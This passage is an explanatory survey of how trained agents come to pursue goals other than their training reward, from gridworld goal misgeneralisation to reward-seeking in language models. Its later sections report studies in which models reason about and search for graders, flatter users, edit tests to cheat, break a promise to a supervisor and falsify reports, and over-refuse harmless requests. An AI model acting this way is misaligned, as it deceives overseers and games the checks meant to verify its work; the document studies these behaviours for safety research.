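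An observer who knows that the untried option pays 1, and assumes that the agent knows this too, will wrongly conclude that the agent values the known option more highly and so has a goal that differs from the training reward. A second observer, who models the agent's beliefs, asks which reward would make the agent's choice the best one given its belief that the untried option has a 40% chance of success. The training reward does, so this observer finds no gap.

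Leike and colleagues cite Bayes-optimal agents in discussing the reward-result gap, since such agents can behave badly even with a correct reward. Whether these agents have a reward-result gap depends on the planner that the observer assumes. The agent's beliefs are part of the planner, and an observer who leaves them out will mistake the agent's ignorance for a preference.

A claim about an agent's beliefs needs its own evidence, because McGregor and colleagues showed that an observer can make any deterministic policy look optimal by choosing suitable beliefs and a suitable goal. To get that evidence, the developers could show the agent reliable records of the untried option giving a reward of 1. An agent that wants the training reward will switch once it considers the high reward more than 50% likely, whereas an agent that dislikes the option will not.

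The failure extends beyond one unlucky estimate. The uncomputable agent AIXI gives some probability to every computable environment and maximises its expected return. Marcus Hutter, who introduced AIXI, conjectured that its average performance would approach the best possible in each of these environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 and extended the work in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), his 2010 result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over these environments.

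Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how severe the failure can be. For any computable policy, however poor, they constructed a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow it. The prior gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but pays 0 forever once the agent departs from it. As long as the agent conforms, this world produces the same observations as the agent's ordinary mixture of possible worlds, so no evidence can change the odds between the two. If the odds are 1 to $\varepsilon$ and returns lie between 0 and 1, departing from the policy is worth at most

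$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 0.09, so the agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects a return above 0.1 from it. An agent predicting a sequence of bits could get stuck with a policy that gets only every third bit right, although guessing would get half right.

Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, but they trace the failure to a more general problem. An agent that discounts the future has to start using its knowledge early, before it has explored enough to correct its initial biases. It learns to predict the parts of the world it sees and may never see the better ones. They note an exception for worlds where an agent can get from any state to any other, provided the agent looks further and further ahead. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the agent must also consider only worlds of this kind.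 The agent in the example does not meet this condition, because one of its options is irreversible.

Extra exploration helps, but it can be dangerous. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one possible world at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were real. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration of this kind to alleviate AIXI's failure. In the example, the agent would draw the favourable world 40% of the time, so it would soon take the untried option and get a reward of 1 per step. If the option had instead been a trap with no reward, the agent would have got 0 forever. It would still count as optimal by the usual long-run standard, because no policy can do better from inside the trap.

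Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a stronger result about agents whose performance is certain to approach the best available in every computable environment. If the true environment does not allow near-maximal rewards forever, such an agent explores so much that, for any event, it eventually either causes the event or becomes unable to. Since that event could be the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

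One proposal is to let a mentor explore on the agent's behalf. The agent is more likely to hand over control the more it expects to learn from doing so, and in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simple test environment with irreversible mistakes, it did better than both a weak mentor and earlier agents that explored for themselves. In the example above, a mentor would help only if it took the untried option at some point, which requires the mentor to know more than the agent does.

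### Telling a wrong goal from a lost ability

If an agent did well in training and does badly in a new situation, it may have lost its ability, or it may have kept the ability and be pursuing something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, base a formal definition on Orseau and colleagues' agent and device mixtures. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its runs $\tau$ there,

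$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

In words, supposing that the policy pursues some goal predicts its behaviour better than supposing that it follows a rule.

The researchers tried this on four types of path in a 20-by-20 gridworld. They generated the paths by fixed recipes, not with trained agents. The scores are again negative log likelihoods, where lower is better.

| Type of path | Agent score | Device score | Probability of an agent |
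|---|---|---|---|
| **As in training:** shortest route to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| **Goal misgeneralisation:** shortest route to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| **Capability failure:** random moves, unless the path happens to meet a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| **Robust behaviour:** shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

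The calculation identifies the capability failure, but it gives the misgeneralising path and the robust one the same probability of coming from an agent. Only the misgeneralising path's low reward distinguishes them, so the definition needs both conditions. The device description doesn't really explain the capability failure, since guessing 50 moves at random would score 69.3.

This is a modest test because the researchers built the paths to fit the categories. They acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over goals is hard and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. For their trained agents, they instead watched what the agents did and proposed a goal that would explain it.

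Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that a little tuning be enough to restore the intended behaviour. One of their examples is an assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it involves flying at night. Alice's true weights for these features are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns from two choices in which she took the only non-stop flight, so weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain her choices equally well. An assistant with those weights books her expensive night flights. It could still do what she wants, because someone would only have to change the weights. However, no change of weights could make it choose by the number of daytime flights, because it doesn't measure that.

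Shah and colleagues' added condition can change how a failure is classified. Suppose a corridor agent has no information about the coin but walks competently to the right end. If a goal predicts its behaviour better than a rule does, this is goal misgeneralisation under Langosco and colleagues' definition. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure, because tuning can't teach the agent to find a coin it can't detect. Their classification points to the right remedy, which is to let the agent see the coin.

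### The first demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues describe their experiments as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. They modified games from Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels, and usually trained each agent on 100,000 levels so that it couldn't succeed by memorising a few.

In CoinRun, researchers trained an agent with the coin always at the right end of the level, then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. When they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent did this much less often, and more randomisation reduced it further.

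It isn't clear whether the coin still influenced agents that had only seen it at the right end. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it would have. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, their agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or invisible, which suggests that it hit the coin only by accident. They also found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them everywhere.

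In a maze, a mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. It later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained mice with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner. Larger regions gave better results, but the mice kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though location no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was.

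A second maze experiment removed location as a clue. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and the researchers then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem is a failure only if the designers wanted lines.

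In another game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, but only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

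The CoinRun agent also had two parts that learned different goals. Many reinforcement learning systems have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values to the end of the level than to other places, and the presence of the coin made no noticeable difference. The researchers then built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going right, through the wall, all 114 times the agent reached it.

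The training reward was for the coin, but the critic's values fit "reach the wall" and the actor's behaviour fits "move right". A developer who took the critic's values as evidence of the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

Shah and colleagues added a case in which the agent causes the change in its surroundings. In their Monster Gridworld, an apple gives a reward of 1 and a collision with a monster gives a reward of -1. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision instead destroys the shield and the monster. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields made sense. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. It still collected some apples, so its apparent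 goal lay somewhere between the intended one and always preferring shields.

Other researchers had trained the agent described earlier, which followed a misleading partner, to learn from demonstrations, not to illustrate a failure. They also trained it to predict the partner's position, but did not reward it for following the partner.

Researchers deliberately constructed most of the other examples. Shah and colleagues say such examples provide little information about how likely goal misgeneralisation is in practice.

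### What makes a wrong goal likely

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn abilities that carry over to new situations, and some other goal must correlate with the reward during training but not afterwards. They expect agents to learn such a goal when it depends on simpler features than the reward does, when it suits the network's inductive bias, or when it gives more frequent feedback. Collecting keys is an example of the last case, because the agent picks up a key before each reward.

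The colour experiment shows how hard it is to predict which goal an agent will learn. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They concluded that the agents detected the goal through one particular colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the agent's preference. This suggests comparing agents trained with different seeds as a check. If they do equally well in training but behave differently in a new situation, training has not determined their goal there.

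Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference, with shape usually mattering more than colour. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a small maze, then had them choose between pairs of other objects. Brown and Young attribute the preference to the inductive bias of convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. But Langosco and colleagues also used convolutional networks, so the type of network alone doesn't determine which feature agents prefer.

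Brown and Young were mainly interested in the order of training. They trained 108 agents on either one goal object or two in succession, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, since a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Goals from the first stage persisted after the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them.

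Their explanation is a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Each stage of training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed target and divides the increase among its features according to how salient they are. Suppose all features are equally salient and start at 0, and the target is 1. Training on a red cross gives 0.5 to "red" and 0.5 to "cross". A red ring is now worth 0.5, so a second stage of training on red rings has to add only another 0.5, half to each feature:

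| Feature | Red cross, then red ring | Red ring only |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| **Cross** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Ring** | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The agent still values crosses, values red more than before, and has learned to value rings only half as much as it would have without the first stage. Brown and Young observed all three effects in their agents. After they fitted the model to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, which is a weakness given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

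A wrong goal can also survive training because the situations that would expose it are too rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied training in which a small proportion $\alpha$ of levels distinguish the true goal from a proxy, another goal that usually leads to the same behaviour. In the corridor, these would be the runs with the coin on the left. A policy that always moves right loses 0.9 in each, so its average loss is $0.9\alpha$. If training stops when the average return is within 0.01 of the best, it can stop with this policy whenever $\alpha$ is below about 1.1%.

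Training could produce such a policy, but it won't necessarily do so. In experiments with three gridworlds, ordinary training on random levels produced misgeneralising policies when levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy were rare. Including about 1% of these levels was enough to prevent this in the gridworld where the proxy for the cheese was a dish. It took around 10% in the one where the proxy was a corner and in the one with keys and chests. So the 2% that worked in CoinRun can't be relied on in other environments.

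### Matching the remedy to the cause

Failures within training are the simplest to fix. Developers can rescale the rewards, change the learning settings, or add potential-based shaping if rewards are sparse. These fixes don't affect which policy is best. If the agent explores poorly, developers can have it explore more where mistakes are reversible, and provide a mentor or other outside information where they are not.

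Leike and colleagues' suggestion to fit the reward to the agent's shortcomings goes further, because the new reward may favour a different policy. It suits a weakness that the developers understand. In the earlier example, a single bonus of more than 1 for taking the untried option would raise that option's value from 4 to more than 5, so the agent would take it. But the developers need to know that the option is actually better, because the same bonus would also lead the agent to take a worse one.

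Adjusting the reward is much less useful when training leaves the goal ambiguous. If the coin is always on the right, a bonus for every step towards the coin is also a bonus for every step to the right, so the agent may learn the same policy as before. The agent needs to train in situations where the two goals conflict. In Monster Gridworld, 100-step training episodes included times without monsters, and an agent trained on them behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps. Similarly, the agent that follows its partner needs to train with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones.

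Developers can't always foresee which situations matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, which doesn't require anyone to identify the proxy in advance. Ordinary training minimises the average regret, so rare levels have little effect. They propose minimising the largest regret in any level instead. The policy that always moves right has a maximum regret of 0.9, however rarely the coin is on the left. A policy that can see the layout could in principle be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible maximum is 0. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in any level, including those it meets after training.

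In practice, a second program looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on them more often. In the maze with cheese near the corner, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, while ordinary training failed. The most capable version could also edit levels and received exact regrets from a program that solved each level. It worked in all three gridworlds at every nonzero proportion of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

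Exact regrets are rarely available, so a more realistic version estimated the best possible return in a level from the highest return the agent had achieved there. In the keys-and-chests environment, this estimate was often too low, because the agent seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests. The version that edited levels then did worse than ordinary training. The method also requires a correct reward in unusual levels and some way to produce those levels. If no training level distinguished the two goals, the method succeeded only when the edits could create one that did.

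If no available level separates the possible goals, Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a human when their outputs differ. In the corridor, one model might head for the coin and another for the right end, so the agent would ask for help the first time the coin appeared on the left. The approach may be too cautious if it requires all the models to agree, and it fails if they all learn the same wrong goal. Training them with different random seeds makes this failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

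Fixing a capability failure means improving the agent's abilities in the new situation, through further training there or better information. Some remedies help with both problems. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that propose targets for themselves and use a separate estimator to reject infeasible ones. Learning to judge feasibility teaches the agent what it can reach and makes it less likely to pursue a misguided target. It offers less protection against a wrong target that is easy to reach, such as the right-hand end of the corridor.

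The usual remedy for adversarial inputs is adversarial training, in which developers create misleading inputs and train the agent on them. Leike and colleagues consider this the most effective defence known at the time, but note that nobody had a general definition of an adversarial change. In image recognition, researchers can define one by limiting how much each pixel may change. For an agent that acts in the world, moving the coin to the other end of the corridor could count as an adversarial change or as an ordinary new level.

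## Applying the tests to language models

To find the cause of a gap, developers first have to know which reward they trained the agent on. This is hard to determine for a language model because its training has several stages with different objectives.

### Which reward counts as the training reward

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. The objective is to give the actual text a high probability. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good responses. The university lecture *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner* describes this stage as using the same kind of objective but applying it only to the tokens of the response.

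Reinforcement learning comes next. On mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, an automatic grader gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The method in the lecture samples 16 to 64 answers to each problem and scores each answer relative to the others:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one scores 1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. If 15 are correct, each correct one scores 0.26 and the incorrect one −3.87. If none is correct, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

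For conversation, developers use a reward model trained on human preferences, like the one in the Atari experiments. They usually add a penalty that keeps the new policy $\pi$ close to the policy $\pi_0$ from before this stage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,\tau)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$$

$R(x,\tau)$ is the reward for response $\tau$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each response's earlier probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

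Suppose the earlier model answers a question plainly with probability 0.8 and flatters the user with probability 0.2. The reward model gives 0 to the plain answer and 1 to the flattery, and $\beta$ is 1. The best policy then flatters with probability 0.40. This policy is optimal for the training objective, but it has a regret of 0.60 under the reward model alone, because always flattering would earn 1. Whether the model has a reward-result gap depends on whether "training reward" means the reward model or the whole objective, including the penalty.

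Having several graders adds to the ambiguity. Unit tests may grade a model's code while a reward model grades its conversation, and a real user's request may resemble neither training task. Bronson Schoen, who works on deceptive AI behaviour at the evaluation group Apollo Research, says that there isn't always a single grader, even conceptually, although in many environments models reason about a literal grader and search for it.

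A developer can define the gap for one training stage at a time, using a set of prompts with a known grader and, as a baseline, the model from just before that stage. Anything the model already did before the stage belongs to the baseline.

Even then, a gap may come from a failure of exploration. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes games in which using a key usually works but using a hammer is sometimes better. Reinforcement learning generally improved the models' choices, closing 74% to 95% of the difference in reward between the base model and the best policy on new problems. But when switching to the hammer was rare, training reduced the base model's small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. The models kept earning rewards with the key and seldom tried the hammer, so an observer could easily mistake the result for a preference for keys.

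### Recovering a reward from a model's responses

The idea that a language model's probabilities contain an implicit reward is older than the current attempts to recover one. Direct preference optimisation, a training method from 2023, defines a reward from the ratio between the trained model's probabilities and the baseline's, and never trains a separate reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used the same relationship to extract a separate reward function from a finished model. If the trained policy $\pi_E$ is the best one for the penalised objective, then

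$$R(x,\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_E(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. In the flattery example, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.70 for flattery and −0.30 for the plain answer. The difference is 1, as it should be. An observer who ignored the baseline and looked only at the final probabilities would conclude that the model had learned to prefer plain answers.

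In practice, Beigi and colleagues train a network to solve a guessing task. It receives five responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the baseline, and has to identify the trained model's response. It gives each response a score $R$, and its probability of choosing response $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,\tau_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,\tau_j)}}$$

This is the formula from the Atari reward model, with five options instead of two. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt doesn't change the guesses. The network therefore learns which responses training favoured for a given prompt, but its scores for different prompts may not be comparable.

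To check the method, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each of five known reward models, then tried to recover the reward models. The recovered and original rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs of responses. Their rank correlation was between 0.81 and 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. They agreed more often, 89% to 93%, about which responses belonged in the top tenth. The top tenth matters most for reward hacking because training pushes a model towards the highest-scoring responses.

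They also trained new models from the same baseline on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 compared their responses with those of the original trained models and preferred the new ones 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. A more detailed comparison gives a less uniform picture:

| Policy | Divergence from the original trained model | Score on the original reward | Wins against the original |
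|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline, no further training** | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| **Imitation of the original's responses** | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| **Retrained on the recovered reward** | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| **Direct preference optimisation** | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| **Original trained model** | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

The retrained policy closes 94% of the gap in reward between the baseline and the original, but only about half of the gap in behaviour, as measured by the divergence. So two policies can earn almost the same reward and still distribute their responses differently. The divergences are also uncertain. They range from 0.021 to 0.034 across the five reward models, and the paper's 95% confidence intervals of ±0.02 to ±0.04 are about as large as the estimates.

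Direct preference optimisation uses no separate reward, yet it reproduces the original model slightly better, so a good copy is weak evidence that the recovered reward describes what the original model pursues. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same policy, but say they need only one that explains how training changed the behaviour.

A more basic difficulty is that the experiment treats the training reward as the correct answer and counts every departure from it as an error of the method. If the trained model had a reward-result gap, a perfect method would recover something other than the training reward. A correlation of 0.81 could therefore mean that the method is imprecise, that the model's apparent goal differs from its training reward, or both. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the method on models with a known gap, such as a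 model trained on one reward in situations where another reward fits equally well.

The recovered reward is more immediately useful for finding flaws in the training reward. Beigi and colleagues split it into thousands of learned features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each internal state as a sum of a few of them. They then looked for features that contributed unusually strongly to the recovered reward on known examples of reward hacking. In a model that had learned to write long answers, 22 features stood out, including some for restating a point and for adding unnecessary caveats. When they penalised such features in an overcautious model, it refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, and still refused about 91% of harmful ones.

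These corrections address a mismatch between the intended goal and the training reward. They require 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking, so the developers must already know roughly what it looks like.

### Goal-directedness in a text-based gridworld

A recovered reward doesn't show how strongly a model pursues it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Everitt and colleagues, offers one way to measure this, an ability-adjusted score. The evaluator first estimates what a model can do on the separate parts of a task, then calculates how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. Suppose random choices would earn 10 points, full use of the model's abilities would earn 60, and the model actually earns 40. Its score is $(40-10)/(60-10) = 0.6$.

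*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* summarises the main result, which is that goal-directedness in language models differs measurably from performance and carries over between tasks. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that, in theory, the adjustment could handle some of their problem cases, such as a stone that craves cheese but can't move. But the score still depends on the estimate of ability, so if a model also holds back in the preliminary tests, the evaluator will underestimate its ability and score it too highly.

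The behavioural and representational evaluation instead looks for the agent's internal representation of its surroundings. It uses GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which receives a whole gridworld as text and moves one square at a time towards a goal. The grids range from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. On average, 97% of the model's moves were optimal in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as "go right".

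The model did sometimes collect keys it didn't need. In one set of grids, it had to collect a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

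This resembles the reinforcement learning agent that hoarded keys, but the bias is much weaker. In the grids without a door, 97.2% of moves were optimal, so only around 2% were wasted on the key. The researchers suspect that associations from training, such as keys meaning progress in games, conflict with the goal in the prompt. A language model's goal is also ambiguous in a way that the corridor agent's wasn't, because the model may be pursuing the goal its user set in the prompt, one from its training, or some of each.

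To test whether the mistakes were consistent with the model's internal representation of the grid, the researchers trained a small network to decode a map from the model's activations. The map was correct for roughly 70% to 75% of squares. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but showed the walls poorly. The researchers then calculated the best moves on this map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than the lack of a goal.

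That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because in an open grid two of the four directions usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so even a random move would often be right on an inaccurate map. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one. When the researchers altered the model's internal values, as in the chess experiments, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. The evidence therefore suggests that the model has information about the grid, but there is less evidence about how it uses that information to choose a move.

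A decoder could also recover the model's plans only partly. After the model had finished reasoning, the decoder predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted long plans best using values from before the reasoning began, but even then it got the first five moves right in only 7% of cases.

All these runs are short, whereas agents may now work on a task for hours. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues) studies agents' tendency to drift gradually from their original objective. A high score at the start of a task doesn't rule out later drift.

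### Separating the user's wishes from the grader's verdict

A model that tries to help its user and a model that tries to satisfy its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. To tell which goal a model has, researchers have to create a situation where the two conflict. Ordinary runs can't show this, however many there are, just as no number of training runs could show whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the right end of the corridor.

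One way to test a language model is to put the conflict in the prompt. In one evaluation, the user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained an apparently stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. The example comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model that earns high rewards without thinking about the grader, as in the argument about reward as a shaping force, doesn't count as reward-seeking.

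Such prompts are an unreliable measure, because a capable model may recognise them as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through training, in four steps:

1. They described an imaginary world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python language) and users prefer ordinary loops.
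2. A language model turned each party's preferences into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how an AI model behaved, so that the model under test couldn't simply copy the behaviour.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
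4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning any preferences, and counted how often each one used list comprehensions.

The reversal is essential. In early trials, the documents described the preferences of only one party, and the models inferred that other parties would agree. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using them. With opposite preferences for the two parties, a model can't satisfy both. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

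$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{other prefers } \neg f) - \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers } \neg f,\ \text{other prefers } f)$$

Here $f$ is a feature of the code and $\neg f$ is its alternative. If a copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time when the grader supposedly likes them, and 30% of the time when the other party supposedly does, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model with a fixed habit has a gap of 0, however strong the habit.

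This is close to the causal test by Kenton and colleagues. In that test, a frozen policy usually lacks information about the change. Here the documents supply that information, but they also alter the model.

#### How the later training stages behaved

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model, all from one reinforcement learning run to improve capabilities, with no safety training. The tests covered three harmless choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional European laws. Testing every pair of parties in both directions took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

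Over 14 programming evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader over each of the other three parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among those three parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not just become better at absorbing documents or more obedient to authority in general. The increase was clear in short Python tasks and in a task about promises, but two of the other main evaluations gave mixed evidence.

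The most striking results concern honesty. In the task about promises, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds it can't finish its work without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and leadership that demands honesty, and the other set swapped these priorities.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
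|---|---|---|---|
| **Early** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 runs. Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewarded completion therefore changed the rate little, but learning that it rewarded honesty changed it drastically. One would expect this from a model that already acted as if graders rewarded finished work. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

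The size of the reward-result gap for a reward-seeker again depends on how the training reward is defined. If the reward is whatever verdict the grader gives, the model's apparent goal matches it closely and there is hardly any gap. If the reward is the rule the developers wrote into the grader, such as "pass these tests", the model is pursuing something else, and the difference will show when the grader changes or disappears.

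#### Checks on the method

The researchers first tried the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader and the trained loyalty to users was the weakest of the three. This is plausible, but someone testing an unfamiliar model would not have that explanation and would have got the wrong answer.

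Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two further models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. For list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the cheating more thoroughly.

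Cheating and reward-seeking are different. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. It could do so out of habit, without reasoning about rewards. A reward-seeker, meanwhile, may behave impeccably if it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

The method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that focusing on reward alone also misses related motivations that are about as plausible and carry different risks. All of these motivations might produce a similar grader gap.

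A small gap is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the results became reliable, and models sometimes failed to recall the documents during a task. The same ambiguity applies to the first independent attempt at replication. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The rise in o3 comes from a single training run, so for now it is better to treat it as something reinforcement learning can cause than as something it always causes.

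Other evidence suggests that the o3 result isn't isolated. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that unspoken reasoning about graders increased during the training of its Claude Fable 5 model. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which indicates that the representation had been influencing the model's choices.

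### Which traits training favours

The o3 experiments show that a tendency grew, but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common in a model. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, proposes that more varied training is one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

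A simplified calculation shows why variety could matter. Suppose training has eight rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that succeeds in it. A local habit, such as "add a test for empty lists", works in only one environment. The general strategy "work out what the grader checks and do that" works in all of them, but starts with 1/128 of each habit's weight.

| Environments | Rounds in each | Growth of the general strategy | Growth of each habit | Final ratio of general strategy to habit |
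|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 256 times | 256 times | 1/128 |
| 2 | 4 | 256 times | 16 times | 1/8 |
| 4 | 2 | 256 times | 4 times | 1/2 |
| 8 | 1 | 256 times | 2 times | 1 |

The general strategy never catches up with a single environment, but with eight it does so after the same amount of training. The more carefully built toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. In that model, greater variety can make up for a lower initial probability of reward-seeking, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

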